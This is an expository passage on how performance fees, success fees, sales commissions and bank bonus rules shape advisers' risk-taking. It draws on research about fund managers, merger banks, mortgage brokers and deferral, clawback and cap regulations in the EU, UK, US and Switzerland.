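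Advisers could also make their targets easier. Each year, about 1% of funds with an index target dropped it, and funds that had just trailed the index were more likely to do so. Among funds with a fixed minimum return, 22% lowered it in a typical year, again more often after poor results.

A bonus for beating an index rewards an adviser for moving away from the index. Servaes and Sigurdsson found that the monthly returns of European funds with performance fees varied about 7% more around the average for their category than those of other funds. The funds with performance fees were no more volatile overall, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, because most of a share fund's ups and downs come from the market. If a fund's own movements are unrelated to the market's, the study's average figures imply that a 7% increase in those movements would raise its total volatility by only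 about 1%.

Even that increase came entirely from funds with no upper limit on the fee. A fee with no upper limit can't be symmetric, because a symmetric one would require the adviser to pay investors after a bad enough year. The funds with an upper limit strayed less from their category, but some of them may also have had bonus-only fees, so the limit could explain their caution rather than a penalty.

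The American funds with fulcrum fees strayed further from their indexes than this, with an increase of about 17% in the same units as the European figure. The two studies cover different countries and years and measure the difference from the market slightly differently, so this doesn't show that a penalty increases risk. But it suggests that a fulcrum fee doesn't make advisers stay close to the index.

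Servaes and Sigurdsson conclude that their results don't justify a ban on performance fees, and advise investors to look closely at the target. Some fund companies have since adopted fulcrum fees voluntarily. According to *Carrot and Stick*, prominent active managers called for fulcrum fees in response to investors moving trillions of dollars into cheaper index funds. In 2017, Fidelity International cut its basic fee by 0.1 percentage points and added an adjustment that raised or lowered the fee by a tenth of the difference between the fund's return and the index's, up to 0.2 points either way. Fidelity would have to beat the index by one point to earn as much as before.

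### Bonuses inside the adviser's firm

The 1970 law controls what the fund pays the advisory firm, but an employee of that firm usually picks the investments. The SEC sets no specific limits on how the firm pays that employee, according to *Portfolio Manager* (2018), a summary of research on American managers' pay. Most managers receive a bonus linked to investment performance, even though most advisory firms earn a flat percentage of assets.

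Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan (2019), in *Do Portfolio Manager Contracts Contract Portfolio Management?*, studied how portfolio managers' bonuses affect risk. A typical contract rewards the manager for beating an index and doesn't penalise her for trailing it. A firm with a fulcrum fee can therefore lose fee income in a bad year without the manager losing any pay.

A manager with a success-only bonus gains most from extra risk when her fund is close to the index. Suppose she earns 10 for each point by which the fund beats the index. If it is level with the index at midyear, an even bet of three points earns her 15 on average, compared with 5 for a bet of one point. If it is ten points behind, neither bet can earn her anything. If it is ten points ahead, either bet earns her 100 on average, the same as not betting.

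Lee and colleagues tested this on 3,265 American share funds by comparing how far each fund strayed from its index in the two halves of the year. As predicted, managers whose funds were close to the index at midyear tended to increase their risk more than those far ahead or behind. Managers without performance bonuses showed no such pattern. An earlier draft, *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, reports that the pattern disappears when the researchers compare each fund with a randomly chosen index instead of its own, which makes the result less likely to be a statistical accident.

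Similarly, European funds close to the threshold for a performance fee took somewhat more risk in the second half of the year, but a high-water mark almost cancelled the effect.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the contracts cause the change in risk, because the change also appears when they compare funds with performance bonuses to otherwise similar funds without them. But firms choose how to pay their managers, and matching can't account for differences missing from the data. For example, a firm that wants an aggressive fund might both hire a bold manager and offer her a bonus. The SEC also doesn't require firms to publish the exact bonus formulas, so the researchers had to infer the shape of the bonus from general descriptions. The draft's figure for the cost to investors, about $26 billion a year, is best read as a rough estimate.

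Firms and managers also have incentives outside their formal pay. Elton and colleagues cite several studies in which funds that beat an index gain more money from investors than funds that trail it lose. If so, even a flat percentage fee works partly like a bonus with no penalty. However, Servaes and Sigurdsson cite later work that finds no such imbalance.

The threat of losing a contract could lead managers to take either more risk or less. *Risk of Outsourcing* (2026) examines outside firms that run portfolios for a fund company. Such a firm may lose its contract if it does badly, but its income can't fall below zero, so its position resembles an option even if the fee is symmetric. Elton and colleagues expected the threat to make outside managers more careful, and found that these managers did stay closer to their indexes than managers inside the fund company, who lost their jobs less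 often.

A manager who invests her own savings in her fund loses money when it does, which may provide some of the penalty that her bonus lacks. Lee and colleagues find that managers who own more of their fund increase its risk significantly less at midyear. Such a stake can't keep out the risk-neutral impostors in Foster and Young's model, but it seems to restrain ordinary managers who are trying to earn a bonus.

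## Do success fees make merger and sales advisers push bad deals?

A fund's return gives investors a rough idea of what its adviser did for them, but many other advisers earn their fee from an event that reveals much less. An investment bank advising on a merger collects much of its fee when the deal closes, and a mortgage broker collects a commission when a customer takes out a loan. People often call these payments success fees, even though a deal can close and still turn out very badly for the buyer.

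### Closing a deal is not the same as a good outcome

*Investment bank market share, contingent fee payments* (Rau, 2000) gives the example of Emhart, a manufacturer that tried to buy a company called Stanadyne. Emhart agreed to pay its bank $650,000 at the start and another $2.85 million if the purchase went through. For Emhart, success would have meant buying something worth more than it cost. In the three-number notation, the bank's pay in millions of dollars was (3.5, 3.5, 0.65). The bank would have earned as much from a bad purchase as from a good one, so the "success fee" was a volume commission of $2.85 million on top of a fixed payment.

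The contract also added 0.6% of anything Emhart paid above $40 a share to its adviser's fee, so the adviser would have earned slightly more if Emhart had overpaid.

A penalty for failing to close wouldn't help. If the bank had to pay 2.85 whenever a deal it recommended fell through, it would recommend any deal with a better than even chance of closing, however bad for the buyer. It would also have a stronger reason to urge a higher bid, because higher bids are more likely to succeed.

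The bank will be selective only if it also loses when the buyer loses. By the earlier formula for a volume commission, a bank with a contingent fee of 2.85 turns down deals only if a bad one would cost it more than 2.85 in lost reputation and future business. For the bank to turn down every deal with less than a 75% chance of success, a bad deal would have to cost it 11.4, or four times the fee.

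A seller's adviser who earns a percentage of the price may be too eager to accept the first offer, even though she and the seller both want a high price. Suppose an owner values his company at 90 and receives an offer of 100. If he holds out, he might get 110, or the buyer might walk away. With a fee of 1% of the price, the adviser earns 1 if he accepts, 1.1 if holding out works and nothing if the buyer leaves. Her threshold for holding out is therefore about a 91% chance of success. The owner stands to gain or lose 10, so his threshold is 50%.

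A fee of 10% of the price above 90 would solve this problem. It pays the adviser (2, 0, 1), which gives her a threshold of 50%, and it pays her nothing for selling the company for less than it is worth to the owner. Agreeing on the 90 is difficult because the owner can reduce her fee by exaggerating what the company is worth to him.

### Do buyers do worse when more of the fee depends on closing?

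Rau's fee data cover 372 mergers and 388 tender offers completed between 1980 and 1991. In a tender offer, the buyer offers to buy shares directly from the target's shareholders. On average, 39% of the fee that buyers paid their banks in mergers depended on the deal closing, compared with 66% in tender offers. For the five banks with the most business, the figures were 55% and 73%. An earlier study by McLaughlin, which Rau cites, found that over 80% of the average fee in 195 tender offers depended on the deal closing.

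Rau's evidence mostly supports the view that contingent fees make banks concentrate on closing deals, rather than the view that banks accept these fees because they are confident of finding good deals. Banks that had closed a larger share of their past deals went on to win more business, but how well their past clients had performed made no difference. The top five banks closed 86% of the tender offers they worked on, compared with about 75% for the others. They were also no less likely to close offers that lowered the buyer's share price on announcement. Their clients completed 74% of those offers and 65% of the ones that raised it, a difference that could be due to chance.

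Buyers also did worse after tender offers when more of the bank's fee was contingent. In a sample of about 130 offers, Rau's estimate implies that when the contingent share of the fee was ten percentage points higher, the buyer's return over the following year was about 2.2 percentage points lower, relative to the market. This effect is large, but it was weaker at six and 18 months and no longer reliable at two years. In mergers, where banks had less at stake in completion, Rau found no relationship, though that sample had only 70 to 80 deals.

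Other results in the same study fit the theory less well. The top banks had the most contingent fees, yet their clients' shares rose by about 3% when the clients announced a tender offer, while other banks' clients gained almost nothing. Buyers advised by the top banks paid a median premium of 56% over the target's earlier share price, compared with 38% for buyers advised by the smallest banks, but this difference disappeared after Rau allowed for other features of the deals.

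Calomiris and Hitscherich (2007) challenge the idea that these fees show a conflict of interest. In *Banker Fees and Acquisition Premia for Targets in Cash Tender Offers*, they study the fees that target companies, rather than acquirers, pay their banks. They argue that differences in these fees mostly reflect benign features of the deals.

Research on fairness opinions, in which a bank tells a company's board whether a price is fair, gives their argument some support. Cain's *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers* found that between 1998 and 2005 buyers' banks valued targets well above the offer price on average, which made the purchases look like bargains. But banks with larger contingent fees were no more optimistic than others, so the size of these fees doesn't explain the high valuations.

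### Harder deals may have different fees

A buyer who expects a difficult takeover battle has more reason to choose a contingent fee, which rewards the bank for winning. Such battles also tend to push up the price, so the buyer might do badly afterwards whichever type of fee it pays. Rau controlled for whether the bid was hostile, whether there was a rival bidder and how much of the price the buyer paid in shares, but the buyer and its bank probably knew other things about the deal that aren't in the data.

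The bias could also run in the opposite direction. The law firm Thompson Coburn's client guide, *Top ten issues to negotiate in an M&A engagement letter* (2020), explains that banks may ask for a non-refundable fee, particularly in smaller or more difficult deals, which would make the contingent share smaller in the hardest deals. Rau's fee data also cover only completed deals, so they can't show how often a bank talked its client out of a bad one.

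Success fees would make sense if buyers chose their own targets and hired a bank only to complete the deal, just as a success-only bonus suits someone who works on a project but doesn't choose it. According to Rau, McLaughlin considered this explanation and rejected it because clients seem to rely heavily on their bankers' advice. One example was the businessman Robert Campeau, who attributed his decision to raise his bid for Federated Department Stores by $500 million partly to his bankers. This case shows that bankers sometimes influence the price, but it doesn't show how often they do.

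*Done Deal!* (Ecer and Trautmann, 2020), a larger and newer study, addresses the selection problem more directly, using 35,979 deals from 1978 to 2020. Deals were more likely to close when the buyer had a financial adviser, but the buyer also paid more, and its share price did worse when the deal was announced. To check whether advisers caused the higher prices, the study compared similar deals with and without an adviser. It also examined former clients of Lehman Brothers, because the investment bank's collapse in 2008 disrupted these clients' access to advice for reasons unrelated to any particular deal. Both methods suggest that buyers' advisers raise prices.

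This is better evidence about advisers than about their fees, because Ecer and Trautmann compare buyers who had an adviser with buyers who didn't, not advisers on different contracts. They suspect that the buyer's own executives are part of the problem. They cite a finding that about 39% of acquiring companies rewarded their chief executive for completing a deal, and that these rewards didn't appear to depend on how the deal turned out. An executive who also gains from closing may not want to hire a bank that would advise against the deal.

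### Commissions on retail products

In retail finance, the company that makes a product often pays the adviser who recommends it. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2010) models companies that compete for an adviser's recommendation through these payments. *When liability is not enough* (Honda, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2024) builds on that model, and its single-customer version gives a simple formula.

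The adviser chooses between products A and B. She privately knows the probability q that A is the more suitable one. Selling an unsuitable product leaves her worse off by w than selling a suitable one, because of fines, complaints or her own conscience. Honda and colleagues call w her liability. She recommends A when q is above

½ − (A's commission − B's commission) / (2w)

If A pays a commission of 30, B pays 10 and w is 50, the adviser recommends A whenever its chance of being suitable is above 30%. She therefore sometimes recommends A when B is more than twice as likely to be suitable. Doubling w to 100 raises her threshold to 40%. Equal commissions of any size give the right threshold, 50%.

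Stricter liability therefore improves advice if commissions stay the same. But the companies can change what they pay and offer a bonus for repeated sales. Mortgage brokers commonly receive such bonuses. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, explicitly allows payments based on the number of mortgages sold in a given period.

### How companies can cancel out stricter liability

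In the main model of Honda and colleagues, an adviser sees two customers, one after the other. Each company can pay her a commission on every sale and a bonus if she sells its product to both customers. The companies are identical and offer the same terms, so the commissions cancel out, but the bonus still affects her advice. Once she has sold one company's product to the first customer, she can earn a bonus only by selling the same product to the second, even though the two customers are unrelated.

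A bonus lets a company buy the same influence over an adviser for less money. Suppose two companies pay only commissions, and company A expects to make one sale to the adviser's two customers. It could cut its commission by 1 and offer a bonus of 2 for selling A to both. Selling A to the first customer then earns the adviser 1 less in commission, but gives her an even chance of the bonus, and that chance is worth 1. With the second customer, selling A earns her 1 more than before if the first bought A, and 1 less if the first bought B. On average, A's sales don't change. But the company saves 1 on the sale it expects to make, and pays the bonus only a quarter of the time, at an average cost of 0.5.

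If the regulator doubles the adviser's liability, a commission or bonus of a given size has half as much effect on her advice. The bonus is still the cheaper way to influence her, so the companies double it and her threshold returns to where it was. They also cut their commissions, because influencing her now costs more.

The table uses Honda and colleagues' example in which q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and assumes that each company makes 100 per sale before paying the adviser.

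| Liability, w | Commission per sale | Bonus for two sales | Threshold for A if the first customer bought A | Chance that the second customer gets the suitable product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74 | 20 | 17% | 64% |
| 60 | 48 | 40 | 17% | 64% |
| 90 | 22 | 60 | 17% | 64% |
| 160 | 0 | 30 | 41% | 74% |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 75% |

Unbiased advice would give the second customer the suitable product 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess. The bonus therefore removes nearly half the value of the advice to him, and tripling the liability from 30 to 90 restores none of it. A regulator could easily miss this, because the adviser's average pay per customer falls from 82 to 47.

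Liability starts to work once it is so high that the companies have no commission left to cut. In the example, this happens at about 116, which is more than a company makes on a sale. Honda and colleagues warn that very strict liability might drive advisers out of business and give the remaining ones more market power. Ethics training has the same problem as moderate liability. If it makes advisers care more about suitability (a higher w), the companies respond with larger bonuses.

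The exact cancellation depends on the model's assumptions. The two companies have the same costs and sell only through this adviser, customers can't see how she is paid, and her pay can't depend on how well a product turns out. She always recommends one of the two products. In an online appendix, Honda and colleagues drop this last assumption, allow any number of customers, and find that companies still want to use bonuses. It is less clear that real companies could adjust those bonuses precisely enough to cancel the entire effect of stricter liability. Honda and colleagues cite a study of mortgage officers with similar incentives, whose sales jumped at the end of each month while the time they spent processing loans fell.

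### What disclosure does

Disclosure doesn't change how the adviser is paid, so it doesn't directly change her threshold for recommending a deal. It works only if the client reacts, and a client who learns to ignore a biased adviser still doesn't get good advice.

US courts sometimes insist on disclosure in mergers. Bloomberg Law Reports (2011) describes the sale of the chip company Atheros, whose shareholders knew that a "substantial portion" of the fee for the company's bank depended on closing, but not that it was 98%. A Delaware judge halted their vote on the sale until the company disclosed more.

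Shareholders may already be suspicious of a conflicted adviser. Makhija and Narayanan (2007), in *Fairness Opinions in Mergers and Acquisitions*, find that share prices react less favourably to a deal when the bank advising on it also writes the fairness opinion, though the effect is smaller if the bank has a good reputation. Whether the bank's fee was contingent seemed to make no difference, so investors appear to respond more to the bank's double role than to the details of its fee.

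In retail markets, disclosure and caps on commissions can make the choice of products worse. Suppose a suitable product is worth 100 more to a customer than an unsuitable one, and product A costs 20 less to make than product B. Counting the saving, A is the better choice whenever its chance of being suitable is above 40%. With w at 50, the adviser will use that threshold if A's commission is 10 higher, which its maker can afford because its costs are lower. A cap that forces the commissions to be equal raises her threshold to 50%. Disclosure could do the same if it makes customers wary of the product with the higher commission. Inderst and Ottaviani emphasise this benefit of commissions, but the customer shares in the saving only if A is also cheaper to buy.

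### What bans do

Banning bonuses but not commissions works well in Honda and colleagues' model. With w at 30, each company would pay a commission of 70, and the adviser's threshold would be 50% for every customer. But equal commissions don't protect someone who should buy nothing, because an adviser who earns 70 from any sale and loses 30 if the product is unsuitable will sell something to everyone.

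A ban on all commissions removes that incentive too. If the customer pays the adviser the same fee whatever she recommends, even a small concern for suitability will lead her to recommend the product more likely to suit him. The ban may not improve advice immediately, since the bias in Chen and Gesche's experiment persisted after the bonus ended. Customers must also pay for advice themselves, and some may decide to go without.

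Weaker sales incentives also have drawbacks. Honda and colleagues point out that many people put off arranging a pension or savings plan, so if advisers earn less for finding customers, some of these people may end up with no plan. When the companies' costs differ, a ban on bonuses may also shift sales away from the more efficient company.

### A fixed fee for a second opinion

A company can pay a bank a fixed fee for a fairness opinion, but if the same bank also earns a contingent fee on the deal, the fixed fee doesn't change its threshold for recommending the deal. Emhart's bank would still have received 2.85 more for a purchase than for no purchase.

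A separate bank with a fixed fee and no other stake in the deal would earn the same whether or not it approved the price. Its advice would then depend on how much it cared about its reputation, and caring even a little might be enough to make it honest. But a fixed fee gives it no reason to investigate thoroughly, and it may still want to please executives who could hire it again.

*Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) reports that banks' valuations in fairness opinions from 2006 to 2016 revealed something about target companies' value that the share price before the deal didn't reflect. But the banks had also partly adjusted the valuations to justify the price already agreed.

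The threat of lawsuits may not make banks more careful. Verdi, in *Strategic valuations in M&A fairness opinions*, finds that banks working for target companies produced lower valuations when the risk of litigation was high, especially where managers' interests were more likely to conflict with shareholders'. A lower valuation makes the buyer's offer look more generous, and Verdi finds that it also makes shareholders less likely to go to court for a better price.

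## Can rules on bankers' pay put the penalty back?

Bankers take risks that may not go wrong for years, and taxpayers can bear some of the losses. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators in many countries began to set rules for how banks pay the people who take these risks. The rules changed bankers' contracts, but it is much less clear that they made banks safer.

Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that collapsed in 2023, is an example of what worried the regulators. It awarded 39.8 billion francs in bonuses for 2010 to 2022 and lost 33.7 billion over the same period. These figures come from *Änderung des Bankengesetzes* (Eidgenössisches Finanzdepartement, 2026), the Swiss finance ministry's report on a proposed banking law. They show that employees could be well paid while shareholders lost money, though not that the bonuses caused the losses.

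### What each rule does to the three payments

A bonus cap limits a banker's bonus, usually to a multiple of her salary, and so lowers her success pay. Deferral makes the bank wait before paying the bonus. Malus and clawback lower her failure pay, malus by letting the bank cancel a deferred bonus and clawback by letting it recover one it has already paid.

Capping a success-only bonus makes the banker more cautious only if she already loses something by failing, such as part of her reputation. But a cap can also shrink the bonuses she could lose. If it halves all the payments in (10, −30, 0), they become (5, −15, 0) and her threshold stays at 75%.

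Deferral doesn't create a penalty by itself, but it keeps money within the bank's reach until failures have had time to appear.

### A trade that fails in its third year

Suppose a trade shows a profit in its first year but may collapse during its third. As in the running example, the bank gains 100 if the trade survives and loses 300 if it collapses, so the efficient threshold is 75%. The trader receives a bonus of 10 at the end of the first year, when the trade looks like a success. If she keeps it even if the trade later collapses, her payments are (10, 10, 0). The bonus is then a volume commission, though the bank may believe it is paying for success.

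If the bank holds the bonus back long enough and cancels it after a collapse, her payments become (10, 0, 0). That is a success-only bonus, and her threshold is still zero. To create a penalty, the bank also has to take money she earned from other work.

Suppose she earns another 10 at the end of every year for routine business, and the bank cancels everything it still owes her if the trade collapses. A longer wait for payment then puts more of her money at risk.

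| Wait before the bank pays each bonus | Routine bonuses lost in a collapse | Pay (success, failure, safe) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (10, 10, 0) | None: she makes every trade |
| 1 year | 10 | (10, 0, 0) | 0% |
| 2 years | 20 | (10, −20, 0) | 67% |
| 3 years | 30 | (10, −30, 0) | 75% |
| 5 years | 50 | (10, −50, 0) | 83% |

With a one-year wait, she has already received the bonus for the trade by the time it collapses, and she loses one routine bonus of the same size. A three-year wait is exactly right in this example, and a five-year wait makes her too cautious. The right length depends on the stakes and on how much she earns from other work, so one rule can't suit every banker.

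Most rules require banks to defer only part of a bonus. The trader's threshold is 67% if this bank defers 60% of every bonus for four years, but 50% if it defers 40%. Paying the deferred money in instalments weakens the penalty further, because the bank owes her less at any given time. If the bank pays the deferred 60% in four equal yearly instalments, her threshold falls from 67% to 49%.

Suppose the bank instead pays every bonus immediately and relies on clawback. After a collapse, it tries to recover the bonus for the trade and three routine bonuses, a total of 40. If it is certain to succeed, her threshold is 75%, the same as with a three-year wait. Her threshold falls to 50% if the bank has an even chance of recovering the money, and to zero if the chance is 25% or less.

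The same arithmetic applies to malus if the bank can cancel bonuses only for misconduct. If the bank can prove misconduct in one collapse out of five, her threshold is zero even with a three-year wait. A rule that punishes only misconduct may deter fraud but does little to discourage an honest trader from taking bad risks.

These calculations assume the bank can at least see that the trade has failed. A trader who hides the risk of a rare disaster may collect bonuses for years before one happens, which is why Foster and Young doubt that clawback can keep out unskilled managers.

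### Why longer deferral can backfire

The example also assumes that the bank changes nothing else in the contract. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, argue that this assumption is the main mistake in the case for regulation. Shareholders design bankers' contracts, and if they want bankers to take large risks, a deferral rule doesn't change what they want. They may well want such risks because lenders expect the government to rescue the bank if it fails, and so charge it too little interest.

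In their model, a manager can work to reduce the chance that the bank will fail in any given year. Shareholders can't see this work, so they pay her a bonus if the bank survives until a certain date. A later date gives better evidence of whether she did the work, but it also makes the bonus worth less to her, because she has to wait longer and the bank may fail in the meantime through no fault of hers.

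Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing each year if a banker is careful and a 10% chance if she is careless. She values money 10% less for every year she has to wait. If she gets a bonus of 10 after one year, provided the bank survives, being careful is worth 0.45 to her. A five-year delay raises that to 1.08, but a ten-year delay makes it only 0.87. Beyond a certain point, a longer wait gives her less reason to be careful.

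When a rule defers bankers' pay, shareholders can make up for the delay by paying a larger bonus and still get as much care as they want. Hoffmann and colleagues compare the extra cost to a tax. The rule encourages care only if it raises the cost of careless management by more than it raises the cost of careful management.

Suppose the cheapest contract for low care pays after three years and costs shareholders 20, while the cheapest one for high care pays after five years and costs 26. If high care is worth only 5 more to shareholders, they choose low care, because high care costs 6 more. Requiring them to defer pay for at least four years might raise the cost of low care to 22 without affecting the cost of high care. High care would then cost only 4 more, so they would choose it.

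A deferral rule works when rival employers would pay the manager well. Her package then has to match their offers, and shareholders who want more care have to make that same package depend on longer survival. If she has no good alternative, shareholders might prefer to encourage care with a larger bonus rather than a later one. The rule could then make high care relatively more expensive and so reduce the care she takes.

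Very long deferral always backfires in the model, even for managers with good alternatives. More care requires larger bonuses, which cost more to delay. If a ten-year minimum raised the two costs in the example to 40 and 55, shareholders would go back to choosing low care.

Adding a bonus clawback to a deferral rule doesn't help in this model, because shareholders already cancel the bonus if the bank fails during the extra waiting time. They can also replace part of the bonus with salary. Clawback can make a difference if it covers salaries too, but only for managers with good alternatives.

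The model applies best to people whose decisions can bring down a whole bank, but real rules cover many more. Hoffmann and colleagues note in a summary of their work that the rules applied to 1,746 employees at Barclays alone in 2020. They conclude that regulators should first make shareholders put more of their own money into the bank, because shareholders with more to lose will want safer pay contracts. Moderate deferral of pay can be a useful supplement if regulators can't raise capital requirements far enough.

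Their earlier paper, *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (2014), studies someone who both wins business and checks its quality. The bank can see new business at once but learns only gradually how careful she was. The trader in the example is in a similar position, since the bank can tell little from her first-year profit about the risk she took.

### What the EU's bonus cap did

A 2013 European Union law limits a banker's bonus to 100% of her fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agree. A bank can comply without cutting her total pay. If she earns a salary of 100 and a bonus of 250, it can change both to 175.

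Before the cap took effect, *Regulating Banking Bonuses in the European Union* predicted such a response, along with more risk-taking and greater difficulty attracting good bankers. An earlier version of the paper was sponsored by an association of financial firms, which had an interest in the outcome.

In *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023) studied executives at EU banks and found that higher fixed pay offset the bonus cap, as predicted. They found no fall in the banks' risk, though they describe this evidence as only suggestive.

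An earlier version, *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation* (2018), found that banks whose executives were more affected by the cap did not become safer, and many of the results pointed to more risk. The published abstract does not claim that risk increased, so the more cautious conclusion is that the cap had no clear benefit.

More executives left after the cap, but the increase came from chief executives at banks that were doing badly, and some shareholders may have welcomed those departures. The 2019 draft of *Compensation Regulation in Banking* found no large outflow of executives from EU banking as a whole, probably because their fixed pay had risen.

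The same draft found that banks earned less for the risks they took. Colonnello and colleagues suggest that higher fixed pay insured executives against poor results and gave them less reason to work hard. Higher fixed pay also leaves less for malus and clawback to take, since these usually apply only to bonuses. But a banker with a higher salary loses more if the bank dismisses her, so her threshold could rise or fall overall.

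### What the UK's deferral rules did

The UK introduced a Remuneration Code in 2010 to make bank executives think further ahead and take less risk. *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) compared UK banks with other UK companies before and after the change. It measured how much each company contributed to risk in the financial system as a whole and how exposed it was to that risk. Both measures rose in both groups, but less for banks.

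This study is the best evidence here for pay rules, but it is easy to overstate. The Bank of England working paper *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* cites it as showing that the code reduced banks' contribution to systemic risk, but the study's published abstract reports only a smaller increase. Governments were also tightening other banking rules after the crisis, so the comparison with companies outside banking can't isolate the effect of the pay code.

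Kleymenova and Tuna's earlier draft, *Regulation of Executive Compensation*, examines the pay contracts. Firms covered by the code deferred more of their bonuses, and there was some evidence that those deferring more became less risky. But the deferred bonuses became less sensitive to performance. If a banker eventually receives her bonus regardless of the outcome, deferral delays the payment but doesn't penalize her for failure.

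Compared with other UK companies, UK banks also had more chief executives leave without being forced out. Kleymenova and Tuna treat this as an unintended drawback of the rules. A chief executive who has done well is more likely to have other offers, so these departures may have hurt banks more than the ones Colonnello and colleagues found in the EU.

Deferral can also cost banks money because executives don't like waiting. Institutional Investor's *Deferred bonuses may not reduce risk taking* describes research by the accounting firm PwC and the London School of Economics, which found that executives value deferred pay at less than its face value. A bank then has to offer more to keep them, or accept a weaker incentive. In the loan officer experiment, even a three-month wait removed the extra effort that a penalty had encouraged.

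Yerramilli (2025) argues that other changes at the time confound the studies of both the EU cap and the UK code, and that the UK's removal of its cap in 2023 offers a cleaner test. The removal also lets researchers study all the staff whose decisions can seriously affect a bank's risk, not just top executives. *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) states that no empirical evidence shows pay restrictions to be either necessary or sufficient to curb bank risk. That seems fair for the cap, but Kleymenova and Tuna's results are at least weak evidence that deferral has a benefit.

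### The rules in the EU and the UK in late 2026

The EU still caps bankers' bonuses. Its banks must also defer 40% or 60% of bonuses for four or five years, depending on the bank's importance and the banker's pay and rank. Banks can cancel deferred bonuses and recover paid ones.

The UK kept most of these rules but abolished the cap in October 2023. According to the Swiss finance ministry, British regulators saw no solid evidence that the cap reduced risk-taking, and some evidence that it had raised fixed pay. They also thought it made the UK less competitive, and that holding senior managers personally responsible for their decisions was a better way to control risk.

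In October 2025, the regulators also relaxed the rules on deferral, aiming to make them simpler. Some senior managers had been waiting up to seven years for their full bonuses. The minimum deferral period is now four years for everyone covered, and banks no longer have to wait three years before paying some staff their first instalment.

The change could weaken the penalty considerably. Suppose the bank in the trading example defers 60% of every bonus. The trader's threshold is 72% if the bank pays this money in five equal yearly instalments from the third year to the seventh, but 49% if it pays four instalments from the first year to the fourth. A bank can still choose a longer wait than the minimum. Clawback may also make up some of the difference, but only if the bank has a good chance of getting its money back.

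### The rules in the United States

American companies have to recover some bonuses, but mainly when their accounts were wrong. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the SEC can make a chief executive or chief financial officer repay bonuses if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2022, listed companies must recover overpaid bonuses from all executive officers after a correction, even if there was no misconduct.

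Neither rule applies if the accounts were accurate and a risk turned out badly. In the trading example, the trader would keep her bonus after the collapse if the bank reported its first-year profit correctly.

Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to write joint rules against bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks at financial institutions. Regulators proposed rules in 2011 and 2016, and some of them proposed the 2016 version again in 2024, but none of these proposals has led to binding rules. In August 2026, the Swiss finance ministry still described the United States as having supervisory guidance on bank pay but no real regulation.

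### Switzerland after Credit Suisse

Swiss law has no general rules on how banks design their bonuses, although the financial regulator, FINMA, sets minimum standards for larger institutions. On 12 August 2026, the government proposed requiring all banks to follow general principles that discourage harmful risks, according to the Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026). At systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the whole economy, the most senior or highly paid managers would also face deferral and clawback.

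According to the finance ministry's list of measures, the deferred part of a bonus would depend on later results and risks, and the bank would have to cancel, cut or recover it if a manager broke the rules. The link to later results could discourage bad risks that break no rules. The effect will depend on how sharply the deferred pay falls after a loss, which the proposal leaves largely to later rules and to the banks.

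The ministry estimates that its pay principles would cost a systemically important bank up to 3.5 million francs to introduce and up to 1 million a year after that. These amounts are small for a large bank, but they don't include what it might have to pay managers to accept riskier contracts.

FINMA (2026) supports the proposals and wants the government to introduce them as a single package. The Swiss Bankers Association disagrees. In *SBVg unterstützt gezielte Reformen, lehnt FINMA als Superbehörde jedoch klar ab* (Schweizerische Bankiervereinigung, 2026), it supports some of the crisis measures but argues that one bank's collapse doesn't justify stricter rules for every other bank. Limiting deferral and clawback to systemically important banks partly answers this objection.

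The public consultation closed on 19 November 2026. The government plans to send a bill to parliament in 2027, and the law could take effect in early 2029 at the earliest, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Switzerland's too big to fail regulatory package* (2026). A separate bill would require systemically important banks to hold more capital against their foreign subsidiaries, so Switzerland is also trying the remedy that Hoffmann and colleagues would put first.

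### Why it is hard to get money back

The Swiss finance ministry acknowledges that clawback is difficult. Banks abroad have struggled to enforce it in court, and a bank that claws back a bonus also has to unwind the taxes and social security contributions on it. Cutting the next bonus is legally safer, but in the trading example, a trader who has received all her earlier bonuses would lose only 10, which leaves her threshold at zero.

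Banks sometimes take back bonuses after a scandal. Goldman Sachs helped the Malaysian state fund 1MDB sell bonds worth 6.5 billion dollars, and one of its bankers took part in embezzling the proceeds. In 2020, the bank paid 2.9 billion dollars to settle with the American authorities. It cancelled or reclaimed 174 million dollars in bonuses, according to Bilanz's *Nun will der Bund den Bankern an die Boni* (2026). That is about 6% of the settlement. Some 67 million of the 174 million dollars came from bonuses that Goldman hadn't yet paid to top managers, including its former chief executive Lloyd Blankfein.

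Even cancelling a bonus can lead to years in court. The Swiss finance ministry cancelled or cut bonuses for the top three levels of management at Credit Suisse, but the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the ministry. *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) reports that the Federal Supreme Court overturned that judgment in October 2026, more than three years after the bank collapsed, and found the cuts lawful.
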